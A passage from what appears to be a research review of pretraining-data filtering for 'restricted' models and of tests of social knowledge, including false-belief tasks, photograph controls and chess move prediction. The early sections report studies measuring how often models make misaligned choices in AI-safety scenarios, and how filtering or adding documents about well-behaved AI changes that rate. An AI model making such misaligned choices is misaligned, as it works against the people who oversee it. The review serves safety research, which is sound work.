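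The researchers designed the blocklist to flag all 230 documents they had labelled as showing intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. It did both, but this doesn't establish 100% recall, because the researchers could see these documents while building the list. If they had set the documents aside until the list was finished, and it had still flagged all 230, the miss rate would have been below about 1.3% by the rule of three. Even that bound would have applied only to similar documents. Most of the labelled set came from pages containing science-fiction terms and from collections of writing on AI safety, so it probably contains few documents that describe AI in unusual words.

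Tice and colleagues tested the models for misaligned choices on two sets of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the first set, of 2,671 scenarios, from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the second, of 1,503, from a textbook. Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on the first set and from 40% to 22% on the second.

These gaps are probably too large to be due to the random seed, but the researchers could not check because they trained only one model per condition. Their error bars reflect variation across eight question formats, not across training runs. They also had no control model trained with unrelated text removed. But on seven general benchmarks, the two models averaged 0.49 and 0.48 after fine-tuning, so the filtered model was not noticeably weaker overall.

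Part of the gap may come from a bias towards options in a particular position. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would make the misaligned choice exactly 50% of the time. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias of any model they trained, so its 45% may partly reflect that bias.

When the researchers left the corpus unfiltered and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well (about 1% of the data), misaligned choices on the first set fell to 9%, a much larger effect than that of filtering. A low rate of misaligned choices therefore doesn't show that a model knows little about AI, since the model with the 9% rate was trained on more text about AI than the unfiltered twin.

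The gap between the twins narrowed when the researchers fine-tuned both on the same conversations. With a prompt that only explained how to answer, the unfiltered model made the misaligned choice on 35% of the article questions and the filtered model on 31%. Adding "You are an AI assistant" raised the unfiltered model's rate to 41% but left the filtered model's at 31%. On the textbook questions, the phrase added about ten percentage points to the unfiltered model's rate and one to the filtered model's. Perhaps only the unfiltered model had strong associations with being an AI assistant. If so, how much such a phrase changes each twin's answers could be a useful measure of self-knowledge. However, this evidence comes from a single pair of models, and many of the scenarios already imply that the reader is an AI.

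These results measure what the models choose, not what they know about AI. Tice and colleagues describe the filtered model as "likely ignorant" of considerations about deceptive AI, but they infer this from its training data. They report no test of this claim or of their statement that the filter kept basic AI knowledge. Their other evaluations cover personality and general ability. One of the general benchmarks, MMLU, includes some questions on machine learning, but they report only its overall score.

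The personality questions come closest to a test of knowledge. The prompt told the models that they were AI systems, and the filtered model's answers were nearer to chance than its twin's. The researchers think this probably reflects a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. But a model that knew how AI systems usually behave could also answer near chance if it had no consistent preference. The researchers released their models, so others could ask them directly what a language model is and how developers train one.

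### Filtering single tokens

A document filter keeps or discards each page whole. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, so an article on growing vegetables in water could lose a phrase about salmonella and keep the rest. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to leave neighbouring subjects such as biology intact.

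They used a sparse autoencoder to find medical tokens. This tool breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They selected 600 features with medical themes. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these strongly, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

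The researchers tried two ways of using the classifier's output. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but the training program doesn't adjust the weights to predict them. In removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words from seeing them in context.

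Filtering tokens rather than whole documents makes a big difference because medical content is so widespread. The classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in these were not medical. Remarks about people are probably scattered similarly through technical writing, so filtering tokens or phrases looks promising for a restricted corpus. But these remarks would be harder to label than medical content. For example, "it was long believed" contains no specialist vocabulary, so the classifier would have to recognise that the phrase describes a state of mind.

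Rathi and Radford expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown in learning. Their measure uses loss, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. For unfiltered models, the loss L on medical text falls with the amount of training computation C roughly as

L = kC^(−α)

where k and α are constants fitted to the results. Suppose a filtered model trained with computation C_f reaches a loss L_f. Using the curve in reverse gives C_b, the computation with which an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss:

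C_b = (k/L_f)^(1/α)

The slowdown is C_f/C_b. For models with 1.8 billion weights, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

Such large slowdowns can correspond to fairly modest differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If α were 0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher than the twin's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher. The largest model used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model.

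Other tests confirmed that the models had learned little medicine. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in science and other subjects outside biology. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, a model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

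The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, which Rathi and Radford take as a sign that filtering works better at larger scales. That is true relative to the twin, but larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, because their loss also fell with scale, though more slowly than the twin's. A claim that a filtered model is ignorant depends on how much that model knows, and the gap can grow just because the twin is learning faster. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend might reverse in very capable models, which could learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses.

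A probe (a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations) could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. Small models trained with token filtering did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The researchers suggest that these models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A restricted model might likewise detect that a passage about people belongs to a subject its training left out, without knowing anything about people.

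Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels to test how much its mistakes matter. A small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further errors did less additional harm. Lowering the classifier's threshold restored some of the lost effectiveness, and larger models could still learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. That would make a filter for content about people much easier to build, since reviewers could label paragraphs instead of individual tokens.

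Random errors are a mild test, though, because they leave only a little of each kind of passage in the corpus. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds repeatedly. If it missed descriptions of belief in mathematical prose, nearly all of them would remain, and the filtered model could learn from them just as well as its twin did.

### Learning without direct examples

Treutlein and colleagues showed with fine-tuning that models can infer what no single document states. Grammar is convenient for studying this in pretraining because linguists can specify which sentences contain a given construction. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024), Patil, Jumelet, Chiu and colleagues studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they removed from a Wikipedia corpus the sentences that directly illustrated it, then trained models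 on the rest. For a few phenomena, they removed only the sentences where the construction occurred with words from the test.

The test used minimal pairs, each made up of two similar sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For example, a model should give "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "herself". Patil and colleagues found that removing the direct examples generally had only a modest effect on accuracy. The models could still learn the patterns from other sentences, but the experiment didn't show which sentences those were.

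Dai and colleagues looked for those sentences with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example counted for slightly more. The method compares two directions in which the weights could change, one that would make the model better at predicting the training sentence and one that would strengthen its preference for the grammatical member of each pair. The more closely the directions agree, the higher the sentence's score. The researchers ranked every sentence this way, excluded the direct examples, and took the top 60,000 that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.

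They then removed these 60,000 sentences and retrained the models. For all 15 phenomena and all five sets of starting weights, accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of matched random sentences. The median extra drop was about 12 points, and the average extra drop for individual phenomena ranged from 3.2 to 44.4. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples for a comparison, removing 60,000 direct examples lowered accuracy less than removing 60,000 indirect ones.

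One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a plural subject and a matching "themselves", but lacks the clause between them that makes the test sentences difficult. The indirect evidence generally resembled the test sentences far more in structure than in vocabulary. Influential sentences used only slightly more of the test's words than random sentences did. Where the researchers could compare structure, the influential sentences contained parts of the relevant construction at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.

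Some of this supposedly indirect evidence may be direct examples that the filters missed, since Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand. Their models were also very small. Even so, the results help explain how a model can learn a pattern after developers have removed the obvious examples of it. Grammar is unusually easy to learn indirectly because almost every sentence contains some. By contrast, a model cannot learn a person's date of birth from text that never mentions it. The ability to model minds probably falls in between, since pages about databases with outdated copies have much the same structure as stories about people with mistaken beliefs.

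The unfiltered twin could help developers find such passages. They could run influence functions on it to see which training passages contribute most to its answers on social questions, remove those that the filter left in, and train the restricted model again. Rathi and Radford also suggest using influence to choose what to filter. Influence functions are only approximate for large models, and they can miss evidence repeated across many passages, because removing any one of those passages changes very little.

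### Interpreting the gap between twins

If the filtered model does much worse than its twin on social questions and about as well on everything else, the removed text must have helped the twin answer the social questions. The filtered model may lack knowledge of people, but it may also fail because it doesn't know a word in the question or has never seen a multiple-choice test. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to familiarize their models with the format, and Rathi and Radford fine-tuned theirs on 122,000 examples before giving them multiple-choice tests. Ordinary practice questions often mention people, so the developers of a restricted model would have to write their own about subjects such as bridges and circuits.

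A small gap is harder to interpret, because sometimes the twin hasn't learned the subject either. Rathi and Radford found that even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on general web pages, so they switched to a collection of educational pages. If they had kept the first corpus, both models would have scored near chance, and the filter would have seemed to have no effect. The twin therefore has to score well above chance before we can learn much about the filter from the comparison.

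Both twins might also score well without using knowledge of people, for example if the correct option is usually the longest. Developers can check for this by showing the models only the answer options. If the scores stay high, the test is faulty.

If the test is sound and the twin does well, a small gap means the filtered model can also answer social questions. It may have learned from passages the filter missed, from indirect evidence, or from fine-tuning data shared by both models. Testing the models before fine-tuning would rule out the fine-tuning data, and a closer audit might find the missed passages. The filtered model might also be working out its answers during the test from information in the questions. If so, limiting both models' reasoning time should lower its score more than the twin's.

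## Behavioural tests of social knowledge in models that use language

Comparing a filtered model with its twin requires questions that test knowledge of people. Psychologists have written many such questions for children, and researchers now give them to language models. These questions are less suitable for a restricted model, which may fail them for reasons unrelated to what it knows about minds.

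### The false-belief task

In a false-belief task, a character's belief goes out of date, and the test-taker has to predict what the character thinks or does. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses items like this one. David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge to cool it. David comes home and wants to put the wine out. The model has to complete the last sentence, which begins "David thinks the wine is in the". The right answer is "garage", because David did not see Marta move the wine.

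The belief has to be false because a model could answer a question about a true belief just by reporting where the wine is. The story includes David's drink so that it mentions each place twice, which stops a model from succeeding by naming the more frequent one. In a matching true-belief story, David knows about the move, and the right answer is "fridge". To pass both versions, a model has to take account of what David knows.

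### The dispute over language models

Michal Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) that a GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on slightly altered versions of Kosinski's stories. In one original story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model correctly predicted that Sam would believe the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%, and it gave 98% in a version where Sam could not read. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave "basket" a probability of 99%. Ullman argues that such failures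 should outweigh a good average, just as failing at 213 × 261 would suggest that a machine had memorised its times tables and not learned to multiply.

Kosinski's revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), made the test stricter. Each task now had eight stories: one with a false belief, three controls with true beliefs, and a reversed version of each. A model had to answer two prompts per story and get all 16 right. Guessing between two answers would solve a task about once in 65,536 attempts. A GPT-3 model from November 2022 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%. The strict scoring makes the weaker result look worse than it is, because a model that answered 90% of prompts correctly, with independent errors, would solve only about 19% of the tasks.

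It was also unclear how well people would do on Ullman's altered stories. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that people and all the models tested were close to perfect on standard false-belief stories. The GPT models again did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but a separate group of 757 people also failed on half of them. Failing an altered item therefore does not prove that a model, or a person, lacks theory of mind. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) traced many failures on the transparent-container stories to models not inferring that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A restricted model would probably lack many such everyday inferences.

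### Where newer models stand

Large models now do well on standard items. On the false-belief stories in *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of several theory-of-mind tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 and GPT-5 scored 89. On faux pas stories, in which somebody says something hurtful without realising it, they scored 79 and 73. Smaller open models varied a lot on false beliefs. Mistral Small (24 billion weights) scored 86, while Llama 3.3 (70 billion) scored 59. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which date from 2025, and would probably score higher.

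Models have done much worse on unusual stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Sclar and colleagues, who used a program to vary who enters, leaves, talks and moves things, and to search for stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o was right on 9% of the stories the program found, and Llama 3.1 70B was right on none. Because the program looked for failures, these figures show that the models had weak spots but don't measure how they would do on a typical story. Models may also fail to act on what they can state. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a game in which two players want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but did not take turns when it played.

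Small open models are a better guide to what a restricted model and its twin might do. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 of them on 192 stories. The best model completed 74.5% of the stories correctly and the average was 56.4%, compared with about 83% for people and 50% for guessing.

Rivière and colleagues followed some of these models through training. In the OLMo 2 family, the models with 7 and 13 billion weights rose above chance only late in pretraining, while the smallest gained little from the same large amount of text. The Pythia models, which had about a tenth as much training text, stayed at chance at every size. An unfiltered twin of similar size and training might therefore be too weak to serve as a positive control, a model known to have the knowledge being tested. The developers would then need either easier questions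 or a larger training budget for both models.

### When a low score doesn't show ignorance of minds

Besides an unfamiliar word or question format, the story form could make a restricted model fail the wine story, if the model has never read about named people doing things. The wording of a question can also hide knowledge that a model has. In Strachan and colleagues' faux pas test, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her that they are horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that this was not stated in the story, which counted as wrong. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 was right every time.

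*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting with true-belief stories to check whether a failure comes from poor comprehension. This identifies models that cannot follow a story at all. But a model can pass them by reporting where the object is, so true-belief stories don't test whether it can keep track of an outdated version of the facts. A better control would test this as well, without requiring the model to reason about a mind.

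Developmental psychology has such a control. In Zaitchik's false-photograph task, from 1990, someone photographs a scene, which then changes while the picture develops. A child who has not seen the picture has to say what it shows. The right answer is the old scene, just as the right answer about David is the garage. In a false-sign item, a market moves to a new street but the road sign still points to the old one, and the child has to say where the sign shows the market to be. The sign is closer to David's belief than the photograph is, because the sign and the belief are both now wrong, while the photograph is still an accurate record of the moment it was taken.

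The belief and photograph tasks have the same logic but may be hard for different reasons. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues gave both tasks to 66 children aged three and four. Similar numbers passed each task (37 for beliefs, 30 to 33 for photographs), but 28 children passed only one, and the correlation between the tasks was 0.15. In a later experiment with drawings, 53% of children answered correctly, compared with 94% when the experimenter pointed to the back of the picture. They concluded that the children had been confused about whether the question referred to the picture or to the real scene. A restricted model could misread the question in the same way, so testers should try several wordings of the photograph items before trusting them as a control.

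### Two worked examples

Suppose a restricted model answers 200 photograph items and 200 belief items, each with two possible answers, and gets 85% of the photograph items and 50% of the belief items right. The 35-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about nine points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The photograph score shows that the model can follow a short story, answer in the required format and distinguish an old record from the present state, so something specific to the belief items must be causing the failures.

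A model could still score 50% in two ways. If half of the belief items involve true beliefs, a model that always names the object's present location will get those right and all the false-belief items wrong. A model that answers at random will get about half of each kind right. The first pattern resembles a three-year-old's, who treats a question about what David thinks as a question about the wine. The second suggests that the model does not understand the question, perhaps because it has not learned the word "thinks".

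Testers can then ask where the wine is now and who moved it, to check that the model isn't failing because of the people's names or the household setting. They can also replace "David thinks the wine is in the" with "David goes to get the wine from the". If the model answers the factual questions well but fails every wording of the belief question, the best explanation is that it doesn't know about minds. As a further check, testers can compare the model with its twin. If the twin scores 92% on photographs and 90% on beliefs, against the model's 85% and 50%, the difference of differences is (90 − 50) − (92 − 85) = 33 points.

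Now suppose the model scores 52% on photographs and 50% on beliefs. These scores don't measure its knowledge of minds, because it also failed the items without minds in them. The testers should rewrite the control in a form that fits the model's domain. Sahin and colleagues used short Python programs. In one version, the program copies a list and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old value. In the other, it gives the list a second name before changing it, so the change shows up under both names. If the model gets these right, the testers should then write belief items that resemble the programs as closely as possible, such as a log of which engineer read which version of a file. If it still fails the programs, the testers don't yet have a behavioural test of its social knowledge.

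### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues tested whether language models solve belief, photograph and Python items in the same way. Working mainly with Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion weights, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a belief, photograph or copied list still matched the current state. They recorded the output of a single attention head (a component that moves information between parts of the text) while the model read one prompt, inserted it while the model read the other, and measured how much the answer changed. Largely the same heads affected the answer in all three kinds of item.

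They also worked out how the activity of 22 of these heads changed when a photograph was out of date, then added that change to the heads' activity while the model read stories about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more than adding the change from belief stories did. The change from Python programs had 75% of the effect.

The stories were simple and followed only three templates, so the models might use other mechanisms for more complicated stories. The researchers have also not ruled out circuits specific to beliefs. But the result makes it more plausible that a model could learn from code and databases much of what a false-belief item requires. A large gap between photograph and belief scores may therefore mean only that the model has not learned that people form beliefs from what they see.

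### Tests that need no answer

A model straight out of pretraining may not answer questions at all, but it always assigns probabilities to the next word. Testers can use these to compare a socially sensible continuation with a senseless one. For the wine story, the measure is the log-probability difference:

Δ = log₂ p(garage | story) − log₂ p(fridge | story)

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 0.12 and "fridge" 0.03, "garage" is four times as likely and Δ is 2. A positive Δ means the model gives the old location the higher probability. When a continuation has several tokens, testers add the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. Longer continuations tend to get lower totals, so the two continuations should be about equally long.

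The same measure works for other kinds of social knowledge. After "The inspector rejected her design for the third time, and she felt", a model with this knowledge should assign a higher probability to "discouraged" than to "refreshed". A control sentence without people might be "After a month without oil, the bearing was", with "worn" and "frosted" as the possible continuations.

Wine is often in a fridge, so a model might give "fridge" a higher probability than "garage" even when it has kept track of what David knows. Comparing the false-belief story with its true-belief partner removes much of this bias. Suppose Δ is −0.5 when David misses the move and −3 when he sees it. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the model fails the false-belief item, because "fridge" is still the likelier word. But "fridge" is only 1.4 times as likely as "garage" in the first story and eight times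 as likely in the second, so seeing the move lowers Δ by 2.5. Trott and colleagues looked for differences like this across all their stories and found them in 14 of the 41 models. Testers who want to show that a model lacks this knowledge should use this more sensitive measure, since it can reveal partial knowledge that accuracy misses.

One weakness of the measure is that it also responds to habits of language. Trott and colleagues found that most models, like people, were more likely to name the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". English speakers often use "thinks" for beliefs they consider doubtful, so a model could pick up this habit without tracking anyone's beliefs. Probabilities can also depend on trivial details. Ullman found that a stray double space changed GPT-3.5's preferred completion of one prompt from "popcorn" to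 "chocolate", so testers should average over many wordings. If a restricted model gives both continuations a probability of one in a million, the ratio between them may be little more than noise, so testers should report the two probabilities as well as the difference.

### Predicting what people choose

Kumar and Garrabrant's main worry was a system that can predict people's verdicts, whether or not it represents their beliefs. A more direct test of that ability is to measure how well a model predicts people's choices. The result is graded, so a model gets credit for predicting people slightly better than chance. Trott and colleagues did this with 613 people's answers to their false-belief stories. The best model's log-probability differences accounted for 26% of the variation between stories in how strongly people favoured one location.

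*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduced Centaur, the largest attempt to predict human choices with a language model. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a set of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of participants excluded from its training data more accurately than the original Llama did, and in almost every experiment more accurately than models psychologists had designed for the task.

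Critics doubted that this makes Centaur a model of human thinking. Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to pick a particular option, and Centaur often still chose what people had chosen under the original instructions. It seems to have relied partly on statistical patterns in the transcripts. A model that predicts people from such patterns could still be a problem for an audit, but if the patterns are peculiar to the experiments, success on Psych-101 does not mean that the model could predict an auditor.

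Fine-tuning a restricted model on Psych-101 would teach it what it is supposed not to know. Testers can instead give it the transcripts as they are and record the probability p it assigns to each choice a person made. Its loss over N choices is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p

This requires only probabilities over a set of options, so it would also work for game-playing systems.

Beating chance on this measure is not enough, because many of the experiments pay people for good choices. A model that knows only arithmetic can work out which option pays more and predict that people will take it. It should therefore have to beat a baseline that assumes rational choice, with some allowance for mistakes. A common version gives option A the probability

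p(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where V_A and V_B are the expected payoffs and β, which testers fit to data from other participants, sets how reliably people choose the better one.

For example, suppose people take the better-paying option 80% of the time. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, and always assigning 80% to the better-paying option gives 0.50. Suppose also that the 80% is an average over two equally common kinds of problem. In one kind, people take the better-paying option 95% of the time. In the other, that option is also the riskier one, and people take it only 65% of the time. A model that predicts both rates can reach a loss of 0.42. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore requires no knowledge of people, and only the last 0.08 is evidence of such knowledge. Even that evidence is not conclusive, because a model might have learned a preference for caution from the safety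 margins in engineering manuals.

### Guessing shortcuts

A shortcut is any way of getting the right answer without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. It can make a restricted model seem to know about people when it doesn't, or make its twin seem to be a valid positive control when it isn't. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends ruling out alternative explanations, such as learned associations, one by one, as researchers on animal minds do.

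A test whose right answer is always the same allows one of the simplest shortcuts. In the faux pas test, the key question is whether the speaker knew about the awkward fact, and the right answer is always no. LLaMA2-70B did better than people on this test. Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and concluded that the model was probably just biased towards attributing ignorance. Including stories with the opposite answer exposes this kind of bias.

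A model can also get the answer from the wording of the question. Marta moved the wine to the fridge herself, so she knows where it is. But when Rivière and colleagues ended the stories with where the character in Marta's role thinks the object is, the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model favoured the old location, even though it could correctly report where the object was at the end and who had moved it. A rule such as "after 'thinks', name the old place" would explain both this mistake and some of the model's correct answers about David.

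In multiple-choice tests, giving the model only the answer options, as with the twins, also shows how much the stories contribute to its score. If a model scores 45% on four-option questions without the stories and 48% with them, the stories added only three percentage points.

For a restricted model, though, a high score without the stories can reflect knowledge of people rather than a flaw in the test. If the options are that Jill felt hurt, magnetic, soluble or rectangular, choosing "hurt" takes some of that knowledge even without the story. Testers should check whether the score comes from the meaning of the options or from features such as their length and position. They can shuffle the options, make them equally long, and add questions about machines in the same format. If the model does well without the stories only when the options describe people, it has probably learned something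 about people.

### Tests that teach

A test can also supply the knowledge it is supposed to detect. Kosinski's story about the cat ended with the statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. A model that had never come across the idea that people miss things when they are absent could learn it from that sentence. Psychologists have found a similar effect in children, who do better on a belief question if the experimenter first asks whether the character knows where the object is.

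A model can also learn from earlier items in a test. Strachan and colleagues presented the items of each test one after another in the same chat, and in the irony test GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on earlier items than on later ones. If a restricted model got 50% right on the first ten items and 80% on the last ten, its average of 65% would overstate what it knew at the start and understate what it could do by the end. The first score would be the better measure of its stored knowledge, while the rise would show how quickly it can use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biology information supplied this way.

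Kosinski avoided this by resetting the model after every answer, so it had no access to earlier items or its own replies. Testers of a restricted model should do the same and keep photograph items out of the prompts for belief items, since an example about an outdated photograph could show the model how to treat an outdated belief. Psych-101 transcripts pose the same problem on a larger scale. Many contain a long series of choices by one person, so a model could learn that person's habits as it reads. Only its first few predictions would then measure what it already knew about people.

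Even a single test item can give the model the knowledge being tested through its wording. Kosinski presented one story sentence by sentence and recorded the model's prediction after each one, which shows where the prediction changes. For a restricted model, the prediction should change when David leaves the house or when Marta moves the wine. If it changes only at a sentence explaining that David doesn't know about the move, the model may have needed the explanation, and the testers should try the story without it.

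## Testing social knowledge in models without language

A model that takes in only board positions, molecules, genomes or simulated scenes cannot be tested with written stories. Testers can still record what it predicts, how it acts alongside people, and how low a probability it gave to events that then happened. These tests require data shaped by what people have done. Games are the richest source of such data. But even a model of molecules could show some knowledge of people, for example by giving higher probabilities to compounds that chemists have chosen to make than to equally stable ones generated by a program.

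### How often chess programs match human moves

Chess is the best-studied case because people have played hundreds of millions of recorded games online, ratings measure each player's skill, and programs can judge how good a move is. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured how often different programs choose the move that a human player made. It used games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is about 1500, to build nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, for players rated from 1100 to the 1900s. The test sets exclude opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with little time left.

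McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared three families of chess programs. Stockfish searches ahead and scores positions by rules that experts wrote. Leela is a neural network that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Maia uses the same kind of network, but they trained it to predict the next move in human games. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million games between players in one rating range.

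Stockfish matched 33–41% of human moves, depending on how far ahead it searched and how strong the players were. The strongest version of Leela matched up to 46%, and the versions of Maia matched 46–52.9%. A player has over 30 moves to choose from on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), so a program that moved at random would match only a few per cent.

Leela matched 46% of the human moves without any knowledge of people because it is designed to find good moves, and people try to find them too. If an opponent takes a queen and the player can take back, nearly everyone does, and so does Leela. All the programs matched people more often in positions where one move was much better than the rest. Leela's score is therefore a baseline, like the rational-choice baseline in tests on Psych-101, and a restricted model that matched 45% of human moves would not have shown that it knew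 anything about people. Maia's best result was only about seven points above Leela's.

No program could match every move because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result so far, 57.1% for Maia-3. On the same positions, the original Maia matched 51.6% and its successor Maia-2 matched 52.0%. Part of the improvement came from showing Maia-3 the previous seven positions as well as the current one. GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7% on this test, beating both earlier versions of Maia, presumably because its training text included many game records.

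### Predicting a player's mistakes

Predicting people's mistakes is better evidence that a chess program knows about people than agreeing with them about good moves. Skill at chess explains the agreement, but it doesn't explain why a program would predict the particular mistakes that players of a given rating make.

In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from, and its accuracy fell for weaker and stronger players. Leela showed no such peak. One medium-strength version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Stockfish matched strong players more often than weak ones even when it could look only one move ahead, so weakening the engine did not make its mistakes human. Early versions of Leela matched the weakest players best, so beginners and half-trained networks may share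 some errors, but these versions never matched more than about 37% of moves. Maia also predicted serious human mistakes better than Leela did in almost every comparison.

For a restricted model, testers could look for positions in which many 1100-rated players make the same losing move, and pair that move with another that loses just as badly but that hardly anyone plays. The log-probability difference from the wine story works here too:

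Δ = log₂ p(common mistake) − log₂ p(rare mistake)

If a model gives the common mistake a probability of 8% and the rare one 1%, Δ is 3, and the difference in quality between the moves cannot explain it. An engine that uses only move quality should have an average Δ near zero. But some common mistakes tempt any player who doesn't look far ahead, so testers should also run engines with a shallow search and subtract their average Δ. They could then repeat the test with positions from games between 1900-rated players. A model that has learned how skill affects play should give the beginners' mistake a lower probability there, provided its input includes the ratings or enough earlier moves to estimate them.

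Testers can also have a model predict whether a player is about to blunder, rather than which move the player will make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained a separate network on this task and tested it on equal numbers of blunders and other moves. It was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. This would be a weaker test of knowledge about people than predicting the move, because a position in which most legal moves lose is dangerous for anyone, and a program could do fairly well by counting the losing moves.

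Another option is to look for known human biases. *Modeling the Centaur* compared Maia's moves with Leela's in positions where the two disagreed, and found that Maia showed most of the human biases it examined. But Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to move a piece backwards, although people are known to overlook such moves. Testing for a single bias is therefore unreliable, because it can miss a model that certainly learned from people.

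All these comparisons use an engine's own move as its prediction of what a person would do. That is fair for Maia, which was trained to predict people's moves. But Leela was trained to win, so it could have information about human play that never affects its choice of move.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a gap can be. Maia-2 is a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which it predicted a blunder for low-rated players and the best move for high-rated ones. For ratings below 1200, it chose the best move in only 14.4% of these positions. They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a move, and the figure rose to 82.8% in positions not used for training. Most of what the network needed to find the best move was evidently present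 while it imitated a weak player. Some of the skill was probably in the new layers, though, because the researchers trained a separate one for each chess concept, and these worked much less well on other concepts. An engine trained to win might similarly have knowledge of people's bad moves that doesn't show in its play.

### Playing alongside people

A chess engine can beat people without any knowledge of them, because an opponent's mistakes help it. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes hurt both players, so a lack of knowledge about people should lower the score.

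*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between competitive and cooperative games with a small example. In the competitive game, a program plans for the worst and chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program assumes that its partner will also play perfectly and chooses a move that would earn them 8 points, but they get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

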